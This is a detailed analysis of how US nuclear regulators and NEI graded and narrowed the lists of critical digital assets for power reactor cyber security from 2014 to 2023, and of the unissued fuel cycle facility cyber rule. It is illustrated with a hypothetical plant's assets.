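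A device containing dormant malicious code may pass every check for months and then fail on an attacker's command. The plant could still respond in time if the failure were visible, but the licensee would have to measure both *d* and *h* from the moment the device misbehaved. NEI measures the available time from the compromise, which could credit the plant with months of checks that could not have found anything.

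The harm also has to take at least as long as the analysis predicts. NEI lets licensees take this time from existing analyses, but an analysis of accidental failure may assume ordinary conditions. An attacker can wait for a heat wave, or for a night when the portable fans are out for repair. If the room overheats in two and a half hours under those conditions, a response that takes three hours is too slow.

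The weakest assumption seems to be that the attacker compromises only one asset, or one group of similar assets, at a time. The ban on counting redundancy helps, but it does not cover the compensating measure. For emergency equipment, NEI requires an alternative that the same attack would not disable. It sets no equivalent condition for indirect assets, so a licensee could rely on a backup device that technicians service with the same laptop as the original asset.

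Staffing is another limit. A guard can stand at one door if its controller fails, but a plant with 50 door controllers is unlikely to have 50 spare guards. Isolation and controls on portable media make a widespread attack less likely, but the plant might still be unable to cope with one, so a careful licensee would repeat the calculation for every asset that one infected laptop could reach.

### The six assets, graded

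At the imaginary plant, the reactor protection processor is graded as direct because it performs a safety function. Its backup channels do not change that grade. The turbine vibration monitor needs no grade because it was never on the list.

The feedwater controller is a balance-of-plant asset, assuming the licensee answered no to NEI's other five screening questions. It can force a shutdown, so it needs all seven minimum protections and whichever of the six additional controls it can support. In 2014, it would have needed the full catalog of controls.

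The emergency fax machine serves only emergency preparedness. Suppose the plant has 15 minutes to notify state and county officials. If staff notice within three minutes that no confirmation has arrived, and take another five to reach the officials by satellite phone, they finish in eight minutes and the machine qualifies for the lighter protections. It would not qualify if an attacker could make it print false confirmations, unless the officials also had to acknowledge the message some other way. An ordinary telephone on the same exchange would not be an independent alternative.

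NEI's worked example is similar. One plant uses an outside company's automatic calling service to summon off-duty emergency staff. If the service fails, employees at a corporate operations center make the calls over a separate telephone system. The plant tests the automatic service every quarter, but these tests alone would not detect a compromise quickly. The more useful safeguard is a procedure that requires the operator to verify each call-out and switch to the backup if the call-out fails.

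The badge-access server fails the indirect test, so it is classed as direct. Suppose an attacker adds an intruder's badge to the list of people allowed into a vital area, and the intruder can walk from the gate to the door in four minutes. If guards compare the server's list with a signed copy once per 12-hour shift, they could find the change almost 12 hours too late. Guards would quickly notice a complete failure of the server and could check identities by hand, but the licensee has to plan for the attack that is harder to notice.

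The maintenance laptop is harder to classify because the result depends on when technicians check it. It cannot affect the protection processor until someone connects it. Suppose the next connection is ten days away. If technicians check the laptop once a month, malicious code could remain undetected for 30 days, so the laptop would not qualify as indirect. If they compare its software with a trusted copy immediately before every connection, they should find the code before it can do harm, and they can replace the laptop with a clean spare within an hour. The laptop would then be indirect, provided the comparison could detect the code.

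However, the laptop's classification probably depends on another provision. NEI's examples of direct assets include those from the sixth interim milestone, which could affect target set equipment. If the protection system belongs to a target set, the laptop is a direct asset no matter how often technicians check it.

| Asset | Revision 0 | Revision 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection processor | Direct | Direct |
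| Feedwater controller | Direct | Balance of plant, with up to six additional controls |
| Turbine vibration monitor | Not listed | Not listed |
| Maintenance laptop | Direct if it can affect a target set; otherwise possibly indirect | The same |
| Emergency fax machine | Emergency preparedness | Emergency preparedness |
| Badge-access server | Direct | Direct |

### How much work the grading saved

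The savings depend on the mix of assets. Suppose the plant lists the 127 devices from the earlier example and all 24 devices in its feedwater system. Applying the full catalog of 100 controls to each device would require 15,100 decisions. If the 87 devices in the protection and badge systems are direct and still need all 100 controls, the 40 emergency devices need four protections each, and the feedwater devices need 13 each, the total falls to 9,172, a reduction of 39 percent. This count excludes the work of grading the assets and running the site-wide programs.

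Grouping similar devices can save almost as much work. If the plant's 50 door controllers are identical, assessing them once avoids another 4,900 decisions without lowering the protection of any device.

The published figures come from South Korea, and none is in hours. Cha and colleagues cite an earlier Korean study, which estimated that giving indirect assets only the minimum protections would reduce controls by 47.1 percent. This was a projection because the Korean regulator had not adopted the method.

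Euom, Kim and Lee (2017), in *Cyber Security Assessment Methodology of Critical Digital Asset in Nuclear Power Plant*, report that only 8.5 percent of a plant's critical digital assets are safety-related, close to the figure of less than 10 percent that NEI gave the commissioners in 2014. The share of direct assets must be larger, because security equipment and some non-safety-related equipment can also be direct. Euom and colleagues warn that so many assets remain direct that some plants could still face "millions of assessment decision points". At 100 decisions per asset, even one million decisions would require 10,000 direct assets, so Euom and colleagues may be counting the separate parts of each control.

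Grading also came late for many plants. The NRC began inspecting fully implemented cyber programs in 2017, and one of its inspection procedures describes Revision 6 as part of the guidance developed before and during those inspections. A licensee that had already assessed its assets against the full catalog could reduce future work by regrading them, but it could not recover the time it had spent. Even an asset in the lowest category needed periodic checks, change reviews and records for as long as it stayed on the list.

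## Removing assets from the lists, 2019 to 2023

NEI 13-10 reduced the work required for listed devices but did not remove any from the list. In 2019, while the petition to narrow the rule was still pending, the NRC and NEI turned to the test for whether a device belongs on the list. Over the next three years, they rewrote that test for each type of equipment without changing section 73.54.

### The 2019 assessment

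NRC staff began assessing the power reactor cyber program in January 2019, ten years after the rule. They wanted to learn from experience so far and help the commissioners decide on the petition. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Completes Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment* (2019), the staff consulted licensees, NEI, FERC staff, cyber security staff at NRC headquarters and the agency's regional inspectors.

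Scoping was the main complaint. Many listed assets seemed to pose no risk to public health and safety, and participants blamed broad definitions, past inspections, and how people had interpreted the rule and its guidance. They also wanted the NRC to align its policy with NERC's current standards. Morgan Lewis reports this feedback as a whole, so it is unclear whether the inspectors agreed with the companies they inspect.

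The staff planned to revise the NRC's guide and the three NEI documents, and eventually to combine them into one. At a public meeting on June 17, 2019, someone asked whether the NRC would mind if guidance changed a plant's commitments while its approved cyber security plan stayed the same. The staff answered that they did not intend to modify commitments (Bergemann, 2019, *Meeting Summary of the Category 2 Public Meeting on June 17, 2019*). The question mattered because every later change to the lists came through guidance.

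The staff finished the assessment in July. Helton (2019), who directed the NRC's division of physical and cyber security policy, then ordered an action plan in the memo *Nuclear Power Reactor Cyber Security Program Assessment Next Steps and Action Plan*. Helton told the staff to start on emergency preparedness equipment without waiting for the plan, and asked for recommendations on listed assets that went beyond NERC's standards. Helton also warned that no change should create an unreasonable risk to the public or damage another part of the program.

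The *2019 Cyber Security Assessment Action Plan* (Beardsley, 2019) divided the scoping work into four projects, due between February and June 2020. NEI wrote a white paper for each, proposing new wording for NEI 10-04 and NEI 13-10, and the NRC reviewed it. Three of the reviews ended about three months late, and the fourth, on security equipment, was at least a year late.

### Balance of plant: zero megawatts in 15 minutes

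Under Revision 2 of NEI 10-04, a balance-of-plant device was a CDA if compromising its function would cause an unplanned reactor shutdown or transient. In the July 2020 white paper, Gross proposed adding the condition "with the generated megawatts being reduced to zero within 15 minutes."

Balance-of-plant equipment is still in scope only if it can affect reactivity. Of that equipment, the licensee now lists only the devices that could take the plant's entire output off the grid within 15 minutes. A scram has this effect because the turbine trips along with the reactor.

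A main feedwater controller therefore stays on the list, since cutting off the reactor's water forces a shutdown within minutes. A valve controller on a feedwater heater, which warms the water on its way back, probably comes off. Misusing it would send cooler water to the reactor and might shift its power by a few percent, but the generator would keep running. A device that slowly spoiled the condenser's vacuum, forcing operators to shut down after an hour, would also come off the list because, although the shutdown would be unplanned, the output would reach zero too late to count.

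Gross's technical argument was about consistency. Licensees had been using very different thresholds for "affecting reactivity", and NERC had changed its standard since the NRC took over regulating this equipment. According to the NRC's *Talking Points*, NERC adopted a standard in November 2012 that rates systems as high, medium or low impact. It requires protection for a device only if misusing the device would harm the grid's equipment within 15 minutes. Gross wanted a nuclear plant to protect its turbine controls to the same level as any other power station.

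NEI's new wording is narrower than NERC's, though. NERC's definition requires an adverse impact within 15 minutes, which could include losing half of a plant's output, while NEI's requires the loss of all output. The new test is also narrower than the least cautious reading of the old one, which counted any change of more than 20 percent in the reactor's thermal power. A device that could cut power by 40 percent met the old test under that reading but does not meet the new one.

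The definitions also differ on when the 15-minute period starts. NERC counts from when a device operates, misoperates or fails to operate. Gross's proposed introduction to NEI 10-04 describes the period as running from the compromise. Read literally, that would exclude a device whose malicious code waits a month before acting. NERC's version makes more sense, and a careful licensee would use it.

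The guidance set a test similar to the one NEI had requested in its petition, which would have kept power-generating equipment in scope only if its failure caused a scram. The NRC denied the petition a year after the guidance.

Grid reliability also determines how much protection a listed device needs. Gross proposed grading plants by the output the grid would lose. A loss of more than 3,000 megawatts would be high impact, and more than 1,500 would be medium. Most nuclear plants would be low impact, though a smaller plant could be medium if the grid depends on it for stability. Low-impact plants would rely mainly on existing programs, such as training, physical protection, isolation and controls on portable media. Medium- and high-impact plants would apply NEI 13-10's seven minimum protections. The proposal would remove the six additional controls for devices that could cause a scram.

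The white paper is inconsistent about which additional devices need the seven protections. One passage includes any device that lacks isolation *or* is outside the protected area, while another includes only devices that meet both conditions. A device that lacks isolation but is inside the protected area therefore gets the seven protections under the first wording but not the second.

### The regulators' questions about the gap

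NRC and FERC staff had questioned an earlier draft in January 2020. The NRC's *Public Meeting to Discuss the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEIs) White Paper* (2020) records that NRC staff asked whether the change would leave exploitable vulnerabilities if the affected components could not trip the reactor. FERC staff pointed out that some assets seemed to be leaving both regulators' oversight. Most nuclear plants were about to join the low-impact category, and FERC staff also cited a 2019 Government Accountability Office report indicating that grid assets in that category might not have enough protection.

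Gross replied that each asset would remain under either the NRC or NERC. The NRC's *Response to NEI White Paper* (2020), a letter of August 14, took much the same view. It found the proposal consistent with section 73.54 and said that balance-of-plant assets affecting reactivity would stay under NRC oversight. Licensees that adopted the new test had to ensure it did not reduce the effectiveness of their cyber security plans, and had to keep their analyses available for inspectors. The letter said it was "not an endorsement" and that the NRC expected NEI to put the changes into its guides.

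This answer settles who has jurisdiction but not who requires protection. The feedwater heater's controller is still under the NRC's rule, which probably exempts it from NERC's standards, yet the licensee no longer has to protect it as a CDA, so FERC's staff had a reasonable concern. Any one such device poses little practical risk to the grid because, by definition, it cannot quickly take a plant offline, but the test does not cover what an attacker could do with several of them together.

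### Emergency preparedness: counting the backup earlier

Under the old test, licensees listed any device that performed an emergency preparedness function. NEI 13-10 then allowed lighter protection if staff had an independent way to do the same job. Under the new test, licensees consider the alternative before listing the device. If a licensee can show that a cyber attack would not harm its ability to perform the function, because other means are available, the device is not a CDA.

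The reasoning is that the rule protects functions, and a backup can keep a function going when one device fails.

NRC staff questioned an October 2019 draft closely at a meeting the following month. As the NRC's *Notice of Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (2019) records, they expected the following:

- The emergency plan must identify any equipment that the licensee relies on as an alternative.
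- Staff must be able to detect a compromise soon enough to switch to the alternative.
- The licensee must check whether the device connects to other CDAs before taking it off the list.
- The licensee must keep records for each removed device so that inspectors can review the decision.

Matt Coulter of Duke Energy, who had designed the proposal, said the emergency plan would define the alternative, staff would have adequate means of detection, and the screening steps would include connections. Detection is the hardest of these to guarantee. NRC staff raised the case of operators who make decisions based on a digital indicator. If an attacker makes the indicator display a believable false reading, the operators may have no reason to check anything else.

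The staff also asked whether a plant could remove all of its emergency devices. Gross found this difficult to answer, but said a plant might have no emergency CDAs if most of its systems were not digital. This answer does not address the harder case of a plant whose systems are digital and all have backups. The test, as described at the meeting, would not prevent such a plant from removing all of its emergency devices from the list.

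An emergency device would now be a CDA only if attacking it could harm the function. Eric Lee, an NRC cyber security specialist, expected licensees to treat any device that met this test as a direct asset, with the full catalog of controls. A device with lighter protection under the old guidance could therefore leave the list or move up to the strictest category. Lee's concern was left for later discussion.

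The NRC's *Response to NEI White Paper* (May 19, 2020) accepted the method after NEI revised the draft. The letter set the same condition about the effectiveness of each plant's plan, and it too was "not an endorsement".

### Safety-related and security equipment

For safety equipment, the old test in NEI 10-04 listed a device if it performed a safety-related or important-to-safety function, or if compromising it would adversely affect such a function. NEI proposed changes to the test in July 2020. The proposal did not address balance-of-plant devices, which NEI's other paper covered. The NRC's *Response to NEI White Paper* (2020), dated August 28, gives the outcome of the review but not the new criteria. The staff compared the proposed method with NRC regulations and the agency's earlier letters and guidance on safety, and found it consistent with NEI 08-09, the industry's template for cyber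 security plans. The conditions were the same as those for the balance of plant.

No revision to the criteria could exempt a device that would disable a safety function if compromised, because the regulation still requires licensees to protect it.

Agreement on security equipment took longer. NEI submitted a white paper in December 2020, and Helton (2021) returned it with comments the following March in *Response to NEI White Paper*. NEI submitted a new version in June 2021, and the NRC accepted it.

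The new text defines "security function" and drops the outright exclusions that the NRC rejected in 2012. It also lets a licensee consider alternate means when deciding whether a security *support* system is a CDA. For example, the air conditioning controller for an alarm station might come off the list if guards could do the station's work from another room. This was the only one of the four papers that could clearly lengthen a list as well as shorten it, at any plant that had wrongly left out the excluded systems.

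### From white papers to guides

NEI combined the four papers into NEI 10-04 Revision 3 and NEI 13-10 Revision 7, both dated October 2021. In *Fee Exemption Request for NEI documents NEI 10-04*, Gross (2021) called this an administrative update because the NRC had already reviewed the contents, and asked the agency to review both documents free of charge by December.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted NEI 10-04 Revision 3 in its entirety on May 20, 2022, ending the two exceptions it had attached to the 2012 version. But it warned licensees not to use guidance for one type of device to decide whether another type was a critical digital asset (CDA). For example, a plant that is allowed to take an emergency telephone off the list because it has a second one cannot use the same argument to remove a reactor protection processor with a backup channel.

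That restriction is sensible, for the same reason that NEI 13-10 bars licensees from relying on redundancy when they grade assets.

The NRC then issued Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 5.71 on February 3, 2023, as Gavrilas informed the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*. On scope, Revision 1 mainly refers readers to the industry's guidance. The NRC announcement does not mention the guidance for security equipment, although the agency had also accepted that part of NEI 10-04. A 2026 draft would revise the guide again.

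For operating plants, the NEI documents probably matter more than the NRC's guide. Of 55 plants, 54 based their cyber security plans on NEI's template and one on the NRC's guide, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

### The six assets after the change

At the imaginary plant, only one asset leaves the list.

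| Asset | NEI 10-04 Revision 2 | NEI 10-04 Revision 3 | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection processor | Listed | Listed | Compromising it would harm a safety-related function |
| Feedwater controller | Listed | Listed | It can force a shutdown and cut output to zero within 15 minutes |
| Turbine vibration monitor | Not listed | Not listed | It affects no protected function |
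| Maintenance laptop | Listed | Listed | Malicious code on it could alter the protection processor |
| Emergency fax machine | Listed by a cautious licensee | Removed, if the backup qualifies | Staff can notify officials by satellite phone in time |
| Badge-access server | Listed | Listed | It performs a security function, so the provision for support systems does not apply |

The plant can remove the fax machine from the list only if the emergency plan names the satellite phone, staff would notice a failed transmission in time, and the machine has no troublesome connection to another CDA. If the machine shares a network with the computer that estimates radiation doses, the plant may have to keep it on the list or separate the two.

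The effect on a whole list is larger. The earlier example had 151 devices: 32 in the protection system, 55 in the badge system, 40 in the emergency response center and 24 in the feedwater system. Suppose that only 12 of the emergency devices matter to the response and that eight of those have a suitable alternative, so four stay on the list. Suppose also that eight sensors and four valve positioners in the feedwater system serve only the heaters and have no link to the main controllers, so the other 12 feedwater devices stay. With the protection and badge systems unchanged, the list falls to 103 devices, a reduction of 32 percent.

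The number of decisions about controls may not fall. Under the graded approach, the 151 devices needed 9,172 decisions, of which 8,700 were for the protection and badge systems, which are unchanged. If the four remaining emergency devices become direct assets with 100 controls each, and the 12 feedwater devices need six protections each, these 16 devices need 472 decisions and the total stays at 9,172. If the four emergency devices keep their lighter protections, the total falls by about 4 percent, to 8,788.

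The two totals match by coincidence. The saving is so small because most of the devices removed from the list already needed little protection. The plant saves only the upkeep of 48 entries, each with its own records, change reviews and periodic checks.

No plant seems to have published counts of its listed assets from both before and after the change. The rough figures in NEI (2014) are for lists made under the old test, and there is no comparable figure for the new one. Plants that had read the old wording cautiously should have seen the largest reductions.

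### Can a removed device still be an attack pathway?

The safeguards against this are fairly good for standalone emergency equipment and weaker for networked equipment in the balance of plant. An attacker who takes over a spare telephone gains little if it connects to nothing important. A feedwater heater's controller cannot trip the reactor itself, but if it shares a network with the main feedwater controller, which can, an attacker could use it to reach that controller.

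For emergency equipment, the NRC's staff insisted that licensees check connections before removing anything, but NEI's 15-minute test has no such step. A licensee has to identify the heater controller under another item in NEI 10-04, which covers any device that would adversely impact a protected function if compromised. On a fair reading, that includes a device an attacker could use to take over the feedwater controller. But a licensee could apply the 15-minute test without going on to consider that item.

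The main technical defense is isolation, either by an air gap or by a one-way link that lets data out but nothing in. In March 2021, the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, wrote to the agency about such links. *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications* (Sampson, 2021) reported on an independent review of the concerns, which covered links from plant systems to outside systems on the internet. Gavrilas reports that the NRC staff revised Regulatory Guide 5.71 partly to address recommendations from their review of the chairman's letter.

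Even a perfect one-way link protects only against attacks from the other side of it. The heater controller is probably on the same side as the feedwater controller, and a technician's laptop could carry malicious code to it. Controls on portable media would have to stop that code. Those controls apply to the listed controller, but the plant might be less careful about what technicians plug into a device that is no longer a CDA.

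A device's connections can also change after it leaves the list. Gross told the NRC in 2019 that licensees would keep monitoring changes to removed emergency devices, and that corporate cyber security programs would protect digital assets that were not CDAs. The monitoring matters because a single new cable could turn a harmless device into a pathway. The corporate programs may be good, but section 73.54 does not require them, so the NRC has less to enforce.

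The NRC can still learn of some attacks on unlisted devices. In April 2023 it proposed a revision of Regulatory Guide 5.83, its guide to reporting cyber events. According to the NRC's notice, the revision clarifies when licensees must report malicious activity against devices that support CDAs or share a network with them. Licensees can report an attack only after someone notices it, however, and unlisted devices may be monitored less.

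Inspectors provide the last check, but they usually start from the list. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, they choose a sample of CDAs before visiting a plant and request detailed information on those. They would find a device that a licensee removed by mistake only if they examined the analysis behind its removal or came across the device while tracing a connection. In 2026 the NRC also moved from inspecting each plant every two years to every three, which cuts cyber inspections from 27 a year to 19.

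## The unissued cyber security rule for fuel cycle facilities

Between 2015 and 2017, the NRC's staff drafted a separate cyber security rule for fuel cycle facilities, section 73.53. The broad rule for power plants had produced equipment lists that were too long, and the NRC and the industry spent years trimming them. Under the new draft, a facility would start with specific harms and identify the devices that could cause them. It would not have to protect a device if something else, itself safe from cyber attack, would still prevent the harm. The commissioners never released the draft for formal public comment, and in July 2025 they approved the staff's request to withdraw it.

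### What the plants do and what could go wrong

Uranium passes through several plants before it reaches a reactor. A conversion plant turns processed ore into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant uses that gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors. A fabrication plant makes the enriched uranium into pellets and loads them into fuel assemblies. Deconversion plants turn leftover hexafluoride into a more stable form.

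None of these plants has a reactor core that could melt. Their hazards are different, and they vary from site to site:

- **Chemical release.** Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form hydrogen fluoride, which is corrosive and poisonous. This is the main danger at a conversion plant.
- **Accidental criticality.** Too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction. The burst of radiation could kill a worker nearby and still have no effect beyond the fence.
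- **Theft.** A few plants hold highly enriched uranium, which a thief could use in a weapon. Ordinary reactor fuel is far less useful for that purpose.
- **Loss of classified information.** Some sites hold secrets about enrichment technology or military fuel.

The NRC sorts most of these facilities by how attractive their material would be to a thief. A Category I facility may hold a "formula quantity" of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. The formula, with all weights in grams, is

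uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium) ≥ 5,000.

Five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or two kilograms of plutonium, is enough for Category I. Category II covers material of moderate strategic significance, and Category III covers material of low strategic significance, which includes ordinary commercial fuel. Conversion and deconversion plants have a different kind of license and fall outside the three categories.

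In its *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rule* (2017), the NRC expected the new rule to cover eight facilities. It gave their variety as the reason for not extending section 73.54 to them. American power reactors use similar types of equipment, so one set of requirements can suit them all, but a conversion plant and a maker of highly enriched fuel have little in common.

### From the 2015 order to the 2017 draft

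Fuel facilities already had some cyber security duties. In 2002 and 2003, the NRC ordered them to evaluate their computer networks, but its guidance dealt mainly with emergency response. Licensees generally answered that a cyber attack would have little effect on emergency response and that they would monitor network security. Category I facilities also had to defend against the design basis threat, which includes cyber attack. As of 2017, the NRC had never inspected how any fuel facility met these requirements.

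An NRC working group set up in 2010 found that some of the networks that run plant machinery had weaker protection than the company's office network. Network diagrams did not seem to show all the connections between devices. Sites appeared to rely too heavily on locks and access control, and had limited means of detecting an attack. Many companies had taken voluntary measures, but mainly to protect their corporate networks. These are the staff's own findings, and the regulatory analysis does not give the number of sites with each problem. But the findings are specific enough to take seriously, and the staff saw further weaknesses on later visits.

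In December 2014 the staff raised the matter with the commissioners in SECY-14-0147, a paper the agency has not made public because it contains security information. The NRC's project page, *Cyber-Security Rulemaking for Fuel Cycle Facilities*, lists the paper's four reasons for acting: a growing threat, the many routes an attacker could use, the difficulty of detecting a compromised device, and the possible consequences. According to the NRC's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2025), the staff gave the commissioners the options of issuing orders, writing a rule, or letting the companies continue their voluntary measures.

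The commissioners chose to pursue a rule on March 24, 2015, and called the work "high-priority." *Proposed Rule* (McCree, 2017) describes how their instructions shaped the draft. The staff had to take a graded approach to identifying digital assets and base the level of protection on consequences. They also had to treat cyber security as only one aspect of a site's security, since existing measures such as access controls might already protect some devices. Licensees would have about 18 months to carry out the final rule.

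From August to October 2015, the staff visited four sites: Honeywell's conversion plant in Illinois and fuel plants run by Westinghouse, Global Nuclear Fuel and BWXT. They held 12 public meetings between June 2015 and June 2017 and showed early versions of the rule text at several of them. Most of the feedback came from industry. Two non-governmental organizations also took part and generally supported having a rule.

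McCree, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the finished package to the commissioners on October 4, 2017, as SECY-17-0099. He asked them for permission to publish the proposed rule and take comments for 90 days.

### Consequences of concern

The draft uses the term "consequences of concern" for the harms that a licensee must prevent. A 2016 version, the NRC's *Requirements for cyber security at nuclear fuel cycle facilities*, sets out four types.

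| Type | Facilities | What the licensee must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Latent: design basis threat | Category I | Loss of a function needed to prevent radiological sabotage, theft of a formula quantity, or loss of control and accounting for that material |
| Latent: safeguards | Category II | Loss of a function needed to prevent unauthorized removal of material, or loss of control and accounting for it |
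| Active: safety | All | An attack that directly causes a radiation, uranium or chemical exposure above a threshold |
| Latent: safety and security | All | Loss of a function needed to prevent such an exposure, or to prevent the loss or disclosure of classified information |

The two safety types use the same thresholds:

- a radiation dose of 25 rem or more to anyone;
- an intake of 30 milligrams or more of soluble uranium by anyone outside the controlled area; or
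- an acute chemical exposure that could cause irreversible or other serious, long-lasting harm to anyone.

A dose of 25 rem is five times what a nuclear worker may normally receive in a year. The uranium threshold mainly concerns poisoning, because soluble uranium damages the kidneys in amounts that give only a small radiation dose.

In an active consequence, the attack directly causes the harm. The NRC's example is a digital controller that overheats, overfills or drops a container until it ruptures. In a latent consequence, the attack disables something that the plant will need later. For example, an attacker could freeze a security camera's image of an empty corridor, which would cause no harm until an intruder used the corridor.

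For the latent types, the consequence of concern is the loss of the protective function, not the theft or exposure that might follow. A licensee would therefore only have to ask whether the plant needs the camera to stop a thief, and could not leave the camera out by arguing that a combined cyber attack and break-in is unlikely.

This test is much more definite than the one for power reactors. It omits "associated with", and for radiation and uranium it replaces the vague "adversely impact" with a number. An inspector and a licensee who disagree about a device can compare dose calculations. The chemical and security items leave more to judgment, since people can differ over which injuries are "serious" and which functions are "needed".

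The 2017 package keeps the types, thresholds and method of the 2016 text. The measures a licensee takes when its normal protections are not working are called "interim" in the 2016 text and "temporary" in the 2017 analysis. The package also proposes a timetable, whereas the 2016 text left the completion date to be set through the approval of each site's plan. A licensee would have 180 days after approval to identify its vital assets and 540 days to put the whole plan into effect.

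### Protecting workers as well as the public

McCree pointed out to the commissioners that the safety thresholds cover people on the site, which was unusual for a security rule. At power reactors, the NRC has typically set security objectives to protect the public. The staff had considered three versions for fuel facilities. The first covered only harm beyond the site, the second added radiation harm on the site, and the third, which they chose, also added chemical harm on the site.

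The case for including radiation harm on the site is strong, because a criticality could kill workers without affecting anyone outside. Including chemical harm extends the rule much further, since a device could qualify if misusing it might permanently injure a single worker. The staff wanted the rule to be consistent with the safety regulations that these plants already follow. Those regulations require most fuel facilities to analyze possible accidents and identify the equipment and procedures, which the NRC calls "items relied on for safety", that keep workers and the public below set exposure levels. A licensee could start its cyber analysis from that list instead of from every computer on the site.

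The existing analyses would not be enough, however, because the NRC does not require them to cover malicious acts. An attacker could cause a combination of failures that an accident analysis had excluded as too unlikely.

McCree contrasted this approach with the Department of Homeland Security's standards for chemical plants, which applied only to sites holding more than a minimum quantity of a listed chemical. A quantity threshold is easier to check because it requires no analysis of individual devices. But it only determines whether a whole site is in scope, and the NRC needed a way to choose among the devices within a site.

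### Finding the vital digital assets

The draft rule screens digital assets in two steps. The licensee first identifies every digital asset whose compromise would result in a consequence of concern. The licensee can leave out classified computer systems that another federal agency has accredited, because that agency already checks their security.

For each remaining asset and its support systems, the licensee then looks for an "alternate means" of preventing the consequence. This can be a guard force, a physical barrier or another digital asset, but it must be an equivalent substitute for the function and be protected from cyber attack. If there is none, the asset is a vital digital asset, and the licensee must apply the security controls for that type of consequence.

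In a hypothetical example adapted from the NRC's own, a digital gauge at a fabrication plant measures the concentration of uranium in a tank and stops the flow if it gets too high. An attacker who made the gauge read low could let uranium build up until it started a chain reaction. The plant calculates that the nearest worker would receive 100 rem, four times the threshold. A technician also tests a sample from the tank every 12 hours, but the concentration could become dangerous within two hours. The gauge is vital because the sampling is too infrequent to count as an alternate means.

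The plant could change that result by changing its equipment. If it added a non-digital device that shuts a valve at the same concentration, that device would be an alternate means, so the gauge would no longer be vital. If it replaced the tank with one too narrow to sustain a chain reaction, compromising the gauge could not cause a criticality, so the first step would exclude the gauge.

Suppose an enrichment plant has a networked alarm on the only door to a storeroom of classified parts. An attacker who silenced it would disable a function that helps prevent the loss of classified material, so the alarm passes the first step. If a guard stands at the door day and night with a radio that does not depend on the plant's network, the alarm is not vital, because the guard would notice an intruder and could call for help without it. If the guard only walked past every four hours, the alarm would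 be vital, because an intruder could come and go between visits.

A second digital gauge on the tank counts as an alternate means only if it is itself protected. Both gauges are vital if an attacker could reach both, but if the licensee protects one, the other is no longer vital. If the licensee protects both, each is a protected alternative to the other, so under a literal reading of the test, neither is vital and the licensee no longer has to protect either. An inspector would presumably insist that one still be treated as vital, but the text should have made this clear.

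### How the method compares with the reactor guidance

Unlike the power reactor guidance, the draft lets an alternate means count for any kind of device, including safety equipment. At power plants, the NRC has accepted alternate means only for emergency equipment and security support systems.

The draft is also stricter because it requires the alternative to be safe from cyber attack, which NEI 13-10 does not require for indirect assets. This condition makes it reasonable to count alternatives for safety equipment.

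Assets that are not vital also stay within the licensee's program. Under the NRC's 2016 text, the licensee would have to evaluate changes to any asset identified at the first step, vital or not. At most sites, a review at least every three years would also cover the alternate means for those assets. If the enrichment plant moved the guard away from the storeroom door, it would have to reconsider the alarm.

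The draft gives less attention to attack pathways and has no separate category for a device that merely gives access to another one. A laptop that loads settings into the tank's gauge should pass the first step, since malicious code on it could falsify the readings. But a licensee might list only the gauge and treat the laptop as a danger that the gauge's controls must address. This would shorten the list, but it would be safe only if those controls covered everything technicians connect to the gauge.

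### Objections to the rule's reach

In a letter of October 19, 2016 setting out the industry's concerns, NEI objected that the rule would cover facilities that do not have to defend against the design basis threat. McCree conceded that only Category I facilities have that duty, but replied that the orders of 2002 and 2003 already required the others to protect against cyber threats. Since then, the threat had grown and the facilities had come to depend more on digital equipment.

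The reply is only partly convincing. According to the NRC, the orders mainly concerned physical attack, and their cyber provision required little more than an evaluation. The better argument is that a criticality accident can kill a worker at a Category III plant as well as at a Category I plant, so the duty to prevent one should not depend on how attractive the uranium is to thieves.

NEI's objection points to a real gap. For a power plant, the design basis threat limits how capable an attacker the licensee must defend against. The 2016 text requires a fuel facility to protect against any cyber attack "capable of causing a consequence of concern", which sets no such limit for a Category III plant. A licensee could still identify its vital assets, but would have trouble knowing when it had protected them well enough. The staff would probably have pointed to the controls in the accompanying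 guide, since a licensee that applied them would have met the NRC's expectations.

NEI also wanted the rule to reflect the outcome of its pending petition to narrow section 73.54. The staff agreed to consider any effect on fuel facilities once the NRC had decided on the petition.

Another dispute concerned computers that other agencies oversee. Some fuel facilities do work for the Department of Energy or the Navy's reactor program, which accredit both classified and some unclassified systems there. Industry representatives wanted all of these systems excluded from the rule. The staff excluded the classified systems but postponed a decision on the unclassified ones because the other agencies were still revising their requirements. The delay was reasonable, but it left companies unsure which rules would apply to those systems.

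### Screening every device

NEI complained about the work of screening digital assets and documenting the vital ones. The method produces a short list of vital assets, but a licensee might have to examine many devices to arrive at it. For example, a plant with 20 vital assets among 2,000 digital devices would still have to account for the other 1,980.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, had a similar concern. In June 2017 it recommended publishing the proposed rule for comment, but wanted the guidance to include more on screening by high-level principles instead of examining every asset in detail. For example, a licensee might exclude every device in an office building at once if the building holds no hazardous or classified material and its network is not connected to the rest of the plant.

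This was good advice, and it suits a rule based on consequences. A licensee that knows where its uranium, chemicals and secrets are can rule out large parts of a site before examining any device. But it could overlook a connection, and the working group had already found network diagrams that seemed inaccurate. The licensee would need to verify that a building or network is isolated before excluding everything in it.

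The staff said that a screening method they had added to the draft guide would minimize the burden. In their formal reply to the committee, McCree (2017), *Draft Proposed Rulemaking 10 CFR 73.53*, they also promised that the burden would not "grow or become excessive". The committee had expected the NRC to discuss the alternative with industry during the public comment period, which never took place.

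### A full program with nothing to protect

Every covered facility would have needed a cyber security team, an approved plan, periodic reviews and a system for checking changes to the plant, even if it had no vital digital assets. McCree listed this among the policy questions for the commissioners.

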